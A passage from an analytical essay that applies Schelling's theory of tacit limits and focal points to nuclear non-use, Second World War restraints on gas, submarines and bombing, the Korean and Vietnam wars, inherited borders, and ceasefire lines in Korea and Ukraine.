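Kahn placed a "barely nuclear war", in which a nuclear weapon goes off by accident or without clear authority, on rung 15 of his escalation ladder, below the no-nuclear-use threshold. This implies that the threshold depends on whether both sides treat a nuclear explosion as a decision to wage nuclear war.

The ladder is compatible with Schelling's claim that limits must differ in kind. The sanctuary threshold is a national border, and "no cities" is simple enough that a few partners in Schelling's exercise would choose it. McNamara (1962) had proposed sparing cities in his "No Cities" speech, saying that if the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim at Soviet forces and not the Soviet population. The speech caused a furor, and he soon played the idea down. In a 1966 survey of the debate, the U.S.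 Naval Institute grouped Schelling with Kahn among those who would not rule out a limited nuclear war.

Kahn's lines above the firebreak are harder to see than the firebreak itself. Many military targets are in or near cities, so an attacker may believe it is sparing a city while the people under attack believe the opposite. No government has had to recognize one of these thresholds during a nuclear war, and they may be much clearer on Kahn's printed escalation ladder than in a headquarters that had lost half its communications.

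### Why nobody has used one since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the attack on Nagasaki. The simplest explanation is deterrence. According to War on the Rocks, American and Soviet leaders never saw an advantage in a nuclear strike because it would clearly have brought retaliation. This explanation works well for the two superpowers but much less well for wars against enemies without nuclear weapons. Schelling's list of such wars includes those fought by the United States in Korea and Vietnam, Israel in 1973, Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Tannenwald added in *The Nuclear Taboo* that countries without nuclear weapons have repeatedly attacked the forces of countries that had them, as China did in Korea and Argentina did in the Falklands. These attacks would have been enormously risky if the attackers had expected a nuclear reply.

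Deterrence can explain some of these cases if we include the target's allies. China and North Vietnam were both allied with the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons. Deterrence explains little about the Falklands, but Britain also did not need nuclear weapons to win there.

Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo, meaning a belief that using them first is wrong, not just the fact that nobody does. This belief developed over time. Soon after the Second World War, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But Truman put the new weapons under civilian control, and in 1948 a United Nations commission classed them with poison gas and germ weapons as weapons of mass destruction. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, fear of radioactive fallout helped create a worldwide protest movement. As non-use continued, it also became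 a habit and then an obligation.

She argued that focal points cannot explain this history, because they depend on culture and politics, and people had to create the line and then defend it. Schelling had said in 1960 that the line was a tradition that governments could strengthen or erode, so her argument fills a gap in his theory more than it contradicts it. The gap is important because the line became conspicuous largely through the efforts of protesters and non-nuclear states, while the most powerful government in the world was trying to erase it.

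Tannenwald describes the moral core of the nuclear taboo as the principle that killing innocent people and causing excessive destruction are wrong. Yet the taboo also prohibits using a small nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea, which need not kill any civilians. A limit on yield or targets would fit the moral objection better, but many such limits are possible and only one covers all nuclear weapons. Convention therefore helps explain where the line runs, even if moral revulsion explains much of its strength.

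Neither convention nor taboo seems to have been the main reason the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. Brodie listed four reasons for American restraint: the stockpile was small; officials underestimated what the bombs could do to targets such as bridges; they believed the invasion was a feint and wanted to save the bombs for a Soviet attack on Europe; and the allies objected. When Truman said late in 1950 that his government had been considering using the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to argue against it. Schelling did not recall anyone in the American government or public worrying much about preserving a tradition of non-use. Truman's horror at the bomb, which Tannenwald documents, may have mattered more.

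By the Vietnam War, the tradition of not using nuclear weapons was much stronger. In 1965, when American aircraft were bombing the North and China was threatening to intervene, Brodie remarked with some annoyance on how completely both sides had disregarded nuclear weapons. Johnson's speech of the previous year suggests that the tradition may explain this, although fear of China and the Soviet Union would also have discouraged their use.

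The best evidence that expectations restrained a government comes from Eisenhower and Dulles. They did not share the revulsion at nuclear weapons and wanted to be free to use them, but they held back partly because they knew that allies and voters felt differently. This fits Tannenwald's account of moral pressure from below and Lewis's point that people can follow a convention because they expect others to, whatever they would prefer themselves.

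The three explanations differ most over what would happen after a nuclear attack. If deterrence explains the restraint, nuclear-armed rivals would have as much reason to be careful as before. If the restraint is a convention, it might collapse, as Schelling warned in 1960. If it is a moral taboo, the attack could revive the horror that sustains the taboo. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling considered both collapse and revival possible and said that we do not know which would happen. Lacking real cases to study, researchers have since turned to surveys and wargames.

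### Small weapons and doctrine in 2026

Governments are still having the argument that Brodie had with the supporters of the firebreak. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and the Pentagon announced in February 2020 that the Navy had deployed it. The review argued that the warhead would make nuclear war less likely by convincing Russia that it could not gain from a small nuclear strike. Critics replied that a more usable weapon would make the line easier to cross.

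Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. It had previously reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the existence of the state was in danger. The new text requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, which leaves more room for interpretation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 and had never covered short-range weapons. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* (Tannenwald, 2021) found the taboo weak in Pakistan and at risk in India.

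Official American language on the question that divided Dulles from Schelling has changed considerably since 1953. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the low-yield warhead but stated that any nuclear attack by an adversary, whatever its yield or location, would fundamentally change the nature of a conflict.

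## Limits in past wars: poison gas, Korea and Vietnam

Schelling's main examples of limits that had held were the Korean War and the non-use of gas in the Second World War, but he wrote before most of the archives opened. Cabinet papers, intelligence estimates and some Chinese and Soviet records now show what leaders thought the limits were and why they kept or broke them.

### Gas, submarines and bombers

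Schelling's theory predicts that a ban on gas should last, because "no gas" is almost the only rule on gas that enemies could find without talking. Britain and Germany both had large stocks and never used them against each other in battle. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of gas, and when war broke out in 1939 the two governments exchanged assurances that they would respect it. Schelling acknowledged that the understanding had antecedents, though he called it largely tacit. Since the protocol had already supplied the obvious rule, it is unclear from the war whether the two sides would have found it without talking.

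The rule against using gas was just as simple in wars where it failed. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, which suggests that fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint that Schelling attributed to the rule's simplicity.

Britain also came close to breaking the rule, which its government weighed against military advantage. In June 1940 the head of the British Army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches. Some of his staff were appalled, but Churchill supported the idea and the forces prepared to do it. "Gas only in defense" was one of the intermediate rules that Schelling thought enemies could not coordinate on, and Germany might well have responded to defensive use with unrestricted use. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on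 London, Churchill asked for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany, and his chiefs of staff advised against them.

Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, used British, German, American and Soviet documents to compare gas with submarine warfare and city bombing, where restraint collapsed. He attributed the difference to the cultures of the armed services, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. Neither the British nor the German army was very enthusiastic about gas, which slowed an advance and burdened the troops who used it. They prepared for it halfheartedly, so it looked unattractive whenever political leaders asked about it.

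Submarines were also subject to a written rule. Under a protocol that Germany accepted in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first getting its crew and passengers to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. A submarine on the surface is easy to damage, and Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Germany responded by lifting the rule for one class of ship after another, and then for whole areas of sea, until it declared a total blockade of Britain in August 1940.

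The restraint on bombing was vaguer. Britain, France and Germany accepted an appeal from President Franklin Roosevelt not to bomb civilians, but they had not agreed on what counted as a military target. German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam on May 14, 1940, and the British cabinet approved attacks on industry in the Ruhr the next day. In late August German bombs fell on central London, apparently by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and in September Germany began its sustained attack on London. Night bombers could hardly have observed a more precise limit. A 1941 British study of photographs found that only a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

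| | Rule in 1939 | Could the enemy recognize a breach? | What the services wanted, according to Legro | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | No first use | Easily | Neither army was keen to use it | Held between Britain and Germany |
| Submarines | Make the crew safe first, with exceptions | Only by knowing what the ship had done | The German navy wanted to attack trade; the British navy had little interest in doing so | Collapsed by August 1940 |
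| Bombing | Attack only military targets | Often not | The British air force believed in strategic bombing; the German one mainly expected to support the army | Collapsed between May and September 1940 |

Both theories fit the last column. The simplest rule survived, and the rule with the most exceptions eroded step by step, as Schelling would have expected. Legro can also explain why two enemies under the same rule behaved differently, which Schelling can't. British submarines kept to the restrictions until the spring of 1940, months after German ones had begun to abandon them, and Britain was more willing than Germany to start bombing the other's industry. A rule's simplicity is the same for both sides, so it cannot explain who breaks the rule first. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of the rules from that of the services' preferences.

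The ban on gas also survived an accident. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought in case Germany used gas first. The gas killed dozens of people. Allied commanders at first hid the cause, partly so that Germany would not conclude that the Allies were about to use gas.

### What each side left alone in Korea

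The two sides in Korea never signed a list of limits, but after China entered the war in the autumn of 1950, a list would have looked roughly like this:

| The United Nations side held back from | The Communist side held back from |
|---|---|
| Sending ground troops across the Yalu, the river between Korea and China | Attacking American bases in Japan |
| Bombing airfields, factories and depots in Manchuria, the Chinese region beyond the Yalu | Bombing the ports in South Korea that supplied the UN armies |
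| Blockading or bombing the rest of China | Attacking the American fleet offshore in strength |
| Using Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan | Sending Soviet-piloted aircraft over UN-held territory |
| Using nuclear weapons | Sending Soviet ground armies |

Schelling thought that Korea's shape had helped keep the war limited, since the country has water on three sides and a river, the Yalu, along most of its northern border. Washington observed the river boundary so closely that in November 1950 it allowed American commanders to bomb the Yalu bridges only at the Korean end.

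The restraint hampered the UN air campaign. The Aircraft Industries Association, which represented American manufacturers, pointed out in a wartime newsletter that UN aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties a day without hitting the main sources of the enemy's supplies. An Air Force linguist who had listened in Seoul to Soviet radio traffic recalled in American Heritage that Soviet fighters flew from airfields around Antung, just across the Yalu, and that American bombers could not attack these airfields.

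Some of the restraint on the Communist side was by choice. In 1952 an American intelligence estimate, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, estimated that China had about 2,100 combat aircraft, including 1,300 jets, and judged that they could attack forward UN airfields and troops and operate over nearby waters. Apart from small raids, they did not. But American bombing also kept them back. Only two of North Korea's roughly 33 usable or repairable airfields, both near the Yalu, could handle jets at the time.

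These limits fit Schelling's theory well. They followed coasts, a river and national borders, and favored neither side consistently, since Manchuria was a refuge for one air force and Japan for the other. They were also more durable than he feared. American pilots sometimes chased enemy fighters across the Yalu, and in October 1950 two American jets attacked a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok by mistake. The United States admitted the error and offered to pay for the damage, and the Soviet Union did not retaliate. Both governments could treat a single violation as an exception when they wanted the limit to continue.

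### Why the 38th parallel did not stop anyone

The 38th parallel, which had divided Korea since 1945, was the most conspicuous line in the country. UN forces drove the North Koreans back to it by the end of September 1950 and then continued north, so its conspicuousness alone was not enough to stop them.

China tried to reinforce the line with a threat. It had no diplomatic relations with the United States, so early on October 3 Premier Zhou Enlai summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. In the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that if American troops cross the parallel, China will *guan*, which can mean to take charge of a matter or merely to concern oneself with it. Panikkar warned him that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, but India would need eighteen to do anything useful, and Zhou answered that this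 was the Americans' affair.

The message was clearer by the time it reached Washington. In *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, Webb (1950) told American embassies that China would send troops if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. This was a limit of kind, defined by the parallel and the soldiers' nationality.

American officials had reasons to discount the warning. Many considered Panikkar too friendly to Beijing. In a telegram of September 29, published by the State Department (1950), a diplomat argued that the logical time for China to intervene had been the summer, when UN troops held only a corner of the peninsula and a large Chinese army would have been decisive. The recent warnings therefore looked like a bluff. The advance was also already under way. South Korean troops had crossed the parallel, and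 on October 7 the UN General Assembly endorsed a unified Korea. American forces crossed in strength within days. In Washington's view, North Korea had also destroyed any authority the line had by invading across it in June.

Chinese and Russian documents make it much less certain that China would have stayed out if the Americans had stopped at the parallel, as most Western scholars once believed. According to *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (Kim 2016), Zhou told Stalin on July 2 that Chinese troops disguised as Koreans would fight if the Americans crossed, and asked for Soviet air cover. Ten days later Mao Zedong offered North Korea 320,000 soldiers without waiting for a crossing. In August he again pressed to intervene, while American troops were still far south of the parallel.

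Mao then hesitated just as the line became important. On October 3, the date of Zhou's warning, Mao told the Soviet Union and North Korea that China would not send troops. He repeated this on October 12, after Zhou had met Stalin, and reversed himself the next day. The diplomat who suspected a bluff was wrong about the outcome, but China had not decided to carry out its threat when Zhou gave the warning.

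Kim argues that Chinese leaders changed their minds because they expected the enemy to halt at a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, across the narrow waist of the peninsula, once Chinese troops arrived. They thought this would leave China in control of the far north without a battle. Schelling, who knew nothing of the Chinese deliberations, had named the waist as the main alternative to the parallel, because an army could advance to it without seeming determined to go farther. Chinese leaders apparently reasoned much as he claimed adversaries do.

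They were wrong about the Americans, and UN forces passed the waist and headed for the Yalu. China's methods may have contributed, because its troops crossed the river at night and hid during the day. Hiding helped them surprise the UN forces, but it also kept them from showing those forces where to stop. China attacked in force in late November, drove the UN armies back, and sent troops south across the parallel at the end of December.

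In just over six months, three armies crossed the 38th parallel, each while it was winning or expected to win. The front settled near the parallel only in 1951, when neither side could expect to conquer the country without unacceptable losses. Schelling's theory concerns where enemies will stop when both want to stop, and the events of 1950 show how important that condition is.

### A limit on what governments admit

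One limit in the table of Korean restraints needs qualification, because the Soviet Union sent no ground armies but did fight in the air. John Schuessler, in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel in air combat and anti-aircraft units, who took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft. Their planes carried Chinese or North Korean markings.

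American intelligence soon learned of the Soviet role. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) recounts a CIA report that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. The 1952 State Department estimate described the fighting over North Korea as a "de facto air war" between Soviet and UN forces. Washington could have embarrassed Moscow by publishing this, but it kept quiet.

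The political scientist Austin Carson tried to explain this silence in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and later in his book *Secret Wars*. He borrowed the idea of a "backstage" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theater. Governments can exceed the limits of a war backstage, where their rivals see them but the public does not. If President Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, voters and members of Congress would have demanded retaliation. By concealing its pilots, the Soviet government also signaled that it wanted to keep the war small. Carson calls the result "tacit collusion" because each government protected the secret without agreeing to.

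Keeping a limit therefore meant something different in Korea than it did for Schelling's officer with a map, who inferred the enemy's restraint from where its bombs fell. American and Soviet forces were fighting each other in the air, and both governments knew it, but the limit held because neither would say so. Within that limit, the number of aircraft mattered less. According to the State Department estimate, the Soviet Union almost certainly thought it could send still more aircraft to North Korea and Manchuria by the same methods without serious risk. Flying them over UN-held territory would have been riskier. This agrees with Schelling's observation that a third division attracts less notice than the first, although the Soviet Union had never officially acknowledged even the first forces it sent.

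China's intervention in Korea shows that even a transparent fiction can help limit a war. Beijing called its armies the Chinese People's Volunteers, although nobody believed that hundreds of thousands of soldiers had volunteered on their own. The label still let China and the United States avoid treating the fighting as a war between them. Dan Reiter asks in the roundtable why denial matters so much when everyone knows the truth, and Goddard observes that Carson does not explore why conventions such as "volunteers" exist. Schelling would presumably answer that governments recognized the label from earlier wars, including the Spanish Civil War, where foreign powers had used it.

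Carson may overstate what secrecy achieved. In the roundtable, Schuessler suggests that great powers fight secretly when their stakes are moderate, and that moderate stakes would make them cautious anyway. Jessica Weeks adds that leaders choose how much risk to run, so risk and secrecy may both follow from the kind of government they lead. Secrecy is also harder now. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators can expose an operation that both governments would rather ignore.

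### Bombing as a message

In Vietnam, American officials tried to communicate through force. In February 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, proposed a campaign of "sustained reprisal" against North Vietnam that Washington could adjust in small steps to match the level of violence in the South. He put the odds of success between 25% and 75%. The bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, began in March. Its planners started in the southern part of North Vietnam and spared most targets around Hanoi, the capital, and the port of Haiphong, so that the North would still have something to lose.

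Schelling contributed to the ideas behind this policy. In *Arms and Influence* he praised the American air strikes of August 1964, which followed reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, as a fitting and intelligible reprisal. Yet he had doubts about a longer campaign. Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes a meeting in 1964 at which John McNaughton, a Pentagon official and friend of Schelling's, asked him what the United States should demand through the bombing. They tried but failed to think of something that North Vietnam could stop doing, that Americans could quickly verify had stopped, and that the North could not resume once the bombing ended.

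Johnson's planners never solved this problem. American attack sorties against the North rose from about 25,000 in 1965 to 79,000 in 1966 and 108,000 in 1967. Hanoi could not have worked out from any of these figures where the increase would end, or how far it would have to cut its support for the southern insurgency to stop the increase.

North Vietnam's leaders had decided before the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign to seek a quick victory in the South, and they saw the American escalation partly as a sign that the Saigon government was failing. They moved people and fuel out of the cities, obtained air defenses from China and the Soviet Union, and sent several times as many soldiers south in 1966 as in 1964. The gradual pace of the bombing gave them time to do this. When Johnson paused the bombing for a few days in May 1965 to invite a response, the North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow returned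 the American note, and Hanoi denounced the pause as a trick.

Wallace Thies, in *When Governments Collide* (1980), argued that such signaling demands too much of governments. A president may intend each raid as a message, but pilots, commanders and diplomats all shape what the enemy sees. In December 1966 Polish diplomats were arranging talks between the two sides when American aircraft struck near Hanoi. Washington had approved the raids weeks earlier, but bad weather had delayed them. Hanoi had no way to know this and could reasonably see the raids as pressure timed for the talks, which never took place. Thies also stressed that the target government has internal disputes, so one faction may use a signal of restraint as evidence that the enemy is weakening.

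Rosen criticized the theory of limited war itself. He argued that its theorists had treated war as a form of diplomacy and had given officers little help with the military problem of defeating the enemy in South Vietnam. When the messages sent through military action failed, the theory offered no way of fighting except to send stronger ones.

Neither criticism shows that focal limits fail. Enemies can converge on a limit only if both prefer it to a wider war. Rolling Thunder was meant to make Hanoi abandon its main aim, and Hanoi preferred to endure the bombing. No conspicuous stopping place could have reconciled that difference. Schelling also claimed that adversaries cannot easily settle on matters of degree, which implies that a finely adjusted bombing campaign would confuse its audience.

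Limits of kind held in the Vietnam War. In 1965 China warned Washington through a British diplomat in Beijing that if the United States bombed China, the war would have no limits. With the Korean disaster in mind, the Johnson administration kept its ground armies out of North Vietnam and its bombers away from a strip along the Chinese border. China sent about 320,000 engineering and anti-aircraft troops to the North over several years, without openly entering the war. Soviet crews also helped with air defense, though Reiter notes that reliable figures for their numbers and losses are still missing half a century later.

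Vietnam counts against Schelling's broader claim that a government's moves reveal what it cares about better than its statements do. A statement can at least specify what would satisfy the government making it. American air strikes showed that Washington was willing to lose aircraft and lives, but Hanoi still had to guess what terms Washington would accept and how long it would keep fighting. The evidence suggests that Hanoi expected to outlast the Americans.

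### Cases chosen because limits held

Schelling picked poison gas and Korea because limits held in both. Suppose a historian finds a conspicuous line in nine of ten wars that stayed limited. If 90% of the wars that escalated also had such a line, having one made no difference. That percentage could easily be high, because maps are full of rivers and borders.

Successful cases can still show that something is possible, as the tacit exchange of Manchuria for Japan does, and they can reveal the reasons behind it. Kim's documents are valuable because they record Chinese leaders forming an expectation about the waist of Korea before anyone knew whether it would be right. The fact that an army halted at a river is weaker evidence, because exhaustion, orders, fear or many other causes could explain it.

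Legro's comparison is stronger than a list of successes because it includes restraints that failed between the same enemies in the same years. Carson looked at several interventions within each of his wars and, by Schuessler's count, explained 12 of 16 correctly. But all of those wars stopped short of open war between the great powers. A case in which secrecy failed and led to a world war would be the most informative, but his sample could not include one.

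## Where wars stop: old borders and lines of contact

Counting every border of a certain kind, including the lines that failed, avoids the problem of picking only cases where limits held. Political scientists have done this for the new borders of the twentieth century, the boundaries of early modern Europe and Africa since independence. They found that old lines strongly influence where states settle, but also what they later claim from each other.

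### New borders on old lines

In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) collected data on international borders created by secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. They compared borders that followed an earlier administrative frontier, such as a provincial boundary, with borders that did not. States mostly reused earlier frontiers rather than drawing lines to separate nations or make defense easier. Borders on earlier frontiers led to fewer territorial disputes, and those that did arise were much less likely to turn into military confrontations.

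The Soviet Union broke up along the boundaries of its fifteen republics, although Soviet officials had drawn these for internal purposes and they left millions of Russians outside Russia. Eritrea left Ethiopia in 1993 with roughly the borders of the former Italian colony. Carter and Goemans argue that an earlier frontier gives negotiators a place to stop making demands, and afterwards helps police, tax collectors and farmers on both sides know where the border is and expect everyone else to respect it.

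Peaceful separations may follow old lines more often than conquests do, and they may also cause fewer disputes for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 borders come from peaceful separation and 100 from conquest, and that 10% of the first group and 40% of the second are later disputed, whether or not they follow old lines. If 90 of the peaceful borders and 30 of the conquered ones follow old lines, 21 of the 120 borders on old lines will be disputed (18%), compared with 29 of the other 80 (36%). Old lines would seem to halve the risk even though they had no effect. A fair test should therefore compare borders that arose in similar ways.

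### When the old line is somewhere else

Scott Abramson and David Carter studied where territorial claims arise in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (2016). They mapped European boundaries from 1650 to 1790 and compared places where a boundary had once run with places where none had. States were more likely to make later claims where they could point to an old boundary. Many of the states that had drawn these boundaries no longer existed, so the claims were not simply old quarrels between the same governments.

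The two findings are compatible. If a new border follows the only old line in the area, no other line competes with it. If it runs elsewhere, a government that wants more land can still demand the old line. Carter (2017), in *History as a double-edged sword*, suggests that this is partly because such a demand is easy to justify, since a leader can present it as a demand to get something back. An old boundary beside a new one seems to make agreement harder, as the second prominent place does in the model with twenty stopping places, although governments, unlike the model's players, can talk.

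Old boundaries explain where states make territorial claims better than they explain when. Abramson and Carter found in *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes* that most territorial claims in Europe came when the region's great powers were in crisis, as in 1848 and 1870. A government may want to restore an old border for decades but wait until nobody is in a position to stop it.

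Hein Goemans and Kenneth Schultz made a finer comparison in *The Politics of Territorial Claims* (2017) by mapping which segments of Africa's borders states had disputed since independence. They could then compare stretches of the same border, which rules out explanations that apply to the whole border, such as the two governments' hostility or relative strength. Claims were more likely where the colonial powers had moved the boundary, leaving two standards for where it rightfully belonged. They were also more likely where the border divided an ethnic group, especially if that group held power in the state making the claim.

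Libya's claim to the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert in northern Chad, shows how two boundaries can compete as focal points. In 1935 France and Italy signed a treaty that would have moved the boundary south, but it never came into force. Libya relied on the 1935 line and Chad on the earlier one. They fought over the strip in the 1980s, and in 1994 the International Court of Justice decided for Chad. Both boundaries were straight lines through empty desert and easy to find on a map, so this did not settle which one to use.

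Focal points cannot fully explain the African results, because ethnic politics gave governments a reason to want some pieces of land and not others, regardless of the line's history.

### Terrain, law and the cost of moving institutions

Some old boundaries follow rivers and ridges, which are good places to defend, and this surely explains some of the places where armies stop. But Carter and Goemans found that defensibility did not guide the choice of new borders, and terrain cannot explain why states keep boundaries that run straight across open country.

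Another explanation is that international law protects existing borders. The United Nations Charter has prohibited conquest since 1945, and under a principle called *uti possidetis*, new states inherit the administrative boundaries of the old ones. African governments adopted a similar rule in 1964. *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (2017) notes that territorial claims have become less common in recent decades, which is consistent with a stronger norm against conquest. But Carter and Goemans's data begin well before 1945, and a norm that protects existing borders cannot explain why states claim land along the borders of countries that have disappeared. The law may itself depend on focal points. Diplomats who wanted a general rule for new states needed existing lines, because any other rule would have required negotiating every border separately.

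The norm may now be weakening. WashU's *David Carter Publishes New Article in Annual Review of Political Science* describes work by Carter and Goemans on why territorial conflicts have increased over the last 10 to 15 years. Future conquerors should feel freer to stop elsewhere if law was the main reason for reusing old lines, but should keep using those lines if they mattered because they were conspicuous.

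Old boundaries may also last because institutions are hard to move, and this is the most difficult rival explanation to rule out. Courts, land records, roads and tax offices all fit the old boundary, so even a government with nobody to bargain with might leave it alone. Carter and Goemans (2018), in *International Trade and Coordination*, found that new borders with a precedent disrupted trade very little, while those without one fundamentally disrupted existing economic networks. The same offices and roads also show people where the boundary is, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of salience. The best evidence would come from boundaries that remain on old maps but have no working institutions. Some of Abramson and Carter's early modern boundaries may qualify, but legal customs and market towns can outlive the states that created them.

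Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, found that discoveries of oil and other resources affected conflict between states only where territorial claims overlapped. Governments that want oil apparently also need a claim that others will recognize, and such claims often come from old boundaries.

### Two lines in Korea

By the summer of 1951 both sides in Korea wanted to stop fighting, which had not been true when armies crossed the 38th parallel in 1950. The parallel had been the border before the war, but the front now crossed it at an angle. In the east, UN troops stood well north of it. In the west, the Communist side held some ground south of it, including Kaesong, where the talks began on July 10.

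The United States had encouraged both focal points. In the spring, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had restricted advances into North Korea, partly so that Chinese and North Korean leaders could see advantages in a line based on the front. In June, Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly told a congressional committee that a Communist withdrawal behind the parallel, with guarantees against another attack, would satisfy American military aims. Communist negotiators later used such statements against the United States.

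The two delegations agreed on an agenda on July 26 and turned to where the armistice line should run. Time reported that they clashed almost as soon as Vice Admiral Turner Joy, the chief UN negotiator, produced his maps. North Korea's General Nam Il wanted the 38th parallel. Joy asked for a line north of the front, arguing that an armistice would also stop the UN's air and naval attacks and that the Communist side should give up land in return. He pointed out that Japan had surrendered before any enemy soldier landed on its home islands. Nam replied that air and sea power had already helped determine where the front was, so Joy was asking to count them twice. He added that the front was close enough to the parallel for the parallel to represent it.

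Nam's first argument was good, but it supported the front rather than the parallel. Joy's objection to the parallel was also strong, since accepting the parallel would have required UN troops to leave good defensive positions in the hills for an imaginary line. Each man could show what was wrong with the other's proposal, but that didn't make his own more acceptable.

On August 10 Joy refused to discuss the parallel any further. Ridgway, the UN commander, reported in a telegram to the Joint Chiefs that Joy would discuss a line based on "military realities" at any time (Ridgway 1951, *Lot 55D128*). Nam repeated his case, and the delegations then sat in silence for more than two hours. On August 23 the Communist side broke off the talks, accusing the UN of bombing the neutral zone around Kaesong.

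During the break, UN forces attacked to improve their positions in the eastern hills. They suffered over 6,000 casualties in the battles for two of them, which soldiers called Bloody Ridge and Heartbreak Ridge. The talks resumed on October 25 at the nearby village of Panmunjom, and Time reported that the Communist side no longer insisted on the parallel. The UN side also gave up most of what it had asked for beyond the front. The line of contact had the advantage that neither army had to retreat to reach it. UN military pressure probably also contributed, but it is difficult to say how much.

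Unlike the parallel, the line of contact had the defect that any attack could move it. The Communist negotiators wanted to fix it immediately. The UN side wanted to use the front on the day of the armistice, to keep up the pressure until then. On November 27 they compromised, agreeing to use the current front if they signed an armistice within 30 days, and otherwise the front at the time of signing. Joy later complained that this had given the enemy a month to dig in safely.

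Choosing the line had taken 124 days, including the 63-day break, or about a sixth of the two years of talks. The 30 days ran out because the negotiators could not agree on the return of prisoners. The U.S. State Department's *Scope of the Coverage* describes the last 19 months of the ground war as a stalemate in which casualties continued, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peace Tent Panmunjom* notes that neither side gained much territory. In July 1953, with the armistice almost ready, China attacked around Kumsong and pushed the front south by several miles. The attack was partly meant to punish South Korea's president for obstructing the settlement, and the rule also let China keep the ground it took. The armistice of July 27 put the demarcation line along the new front, with a demilitarized zone four kilometers wide.

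A return to the prewar border removes the reason to fight for one more hill, because whoever takes it will have to give it back. But the side that is ahead must give up land that its soldiers may have died for. Settling on the line of contact lets that side keep the land, but it rewards attacks until the line is fixed.

### Competing lines in Ukraine

In 1991 Ukraine inherited the administrative border of the Soviet Ukrainian republic, which should have been relatively safe according to Carter and Goemans's findings. Russia nevertheless seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its president, Vladimir Putin, could point to other precedents, including the transfer of Crimea from the Russian republic to Ukraine in 1954 and a tsarist province called Novorossiya.

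At least four lines have since had a place in the diplomacy.

| Line | Who has proposed it | Why it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| The 1991 border | Ukraine, as its legal border | Most states recognize it |
| The line of February 23, 2022 | Ukraine, in the spring of 2022, as a condition for stopping the war | It was the front on the day before the full-scale invasion |
| The boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk regions, together called the Donbas | Russia | They were on everyone's maps before the war, and Russia has annexed both regions |
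| The line of contact | Ukraine, as a ceasefire line | The armies are already there |

Neither government has kept to one line. In May 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a return to the positions of February 23 would be enough to stop the war. That autumn, with its army advancing, Ukraine demanded all of its 1991 territory. In June 2024 Putin asked Ukraine to withdraw completely from four regions that Russia had annexed, two of which lie outside the Donbas. By November 2026 the territorial demand blocking the talks was for the rest of Donetsk region (Zoria, 2026, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*).

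Zelensky now offers to stop at the front. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) explains that this would not include recognizing Russia's annexations. Ukraine proposes one line for its army and keeps another for its legal claims. Such an arrangement can last a long time, as the Line of Control in Kashmir has. Keeping its claims makes the front easier for Ukraine to accept, but Russia would not get the legal title it also wants.

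The area in dispute is small. *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) reported that Russia wants about 6,000 square kilometers more, or 1% of Ukraine. This land matters partly because it includes cities that Ukraine still holds, and partly because of what each side would infer from a concession. If Russia stopped at the regional boundary, it could say that it had taken the Donbas and was finished. If Ukraine withdrew to that boundary without being defeated, it would have to persuade Russia that it would not also withdraw from the next region under pressure. Schelling's negotiator who goes from 50% to 49% has the same problem, but here the two sides have different focal points, the regional boundary for Russia and the current front line for Ukraine.

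American mediators have tried to avoid the choice. In October 2026 they proposed a demilitarized zone in the Donbas, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). Kyiv refused to surrender territory, while Putin insisted that the land had always been Russia's. A zone also requires the two sides to agree on two boundaries instead of one.

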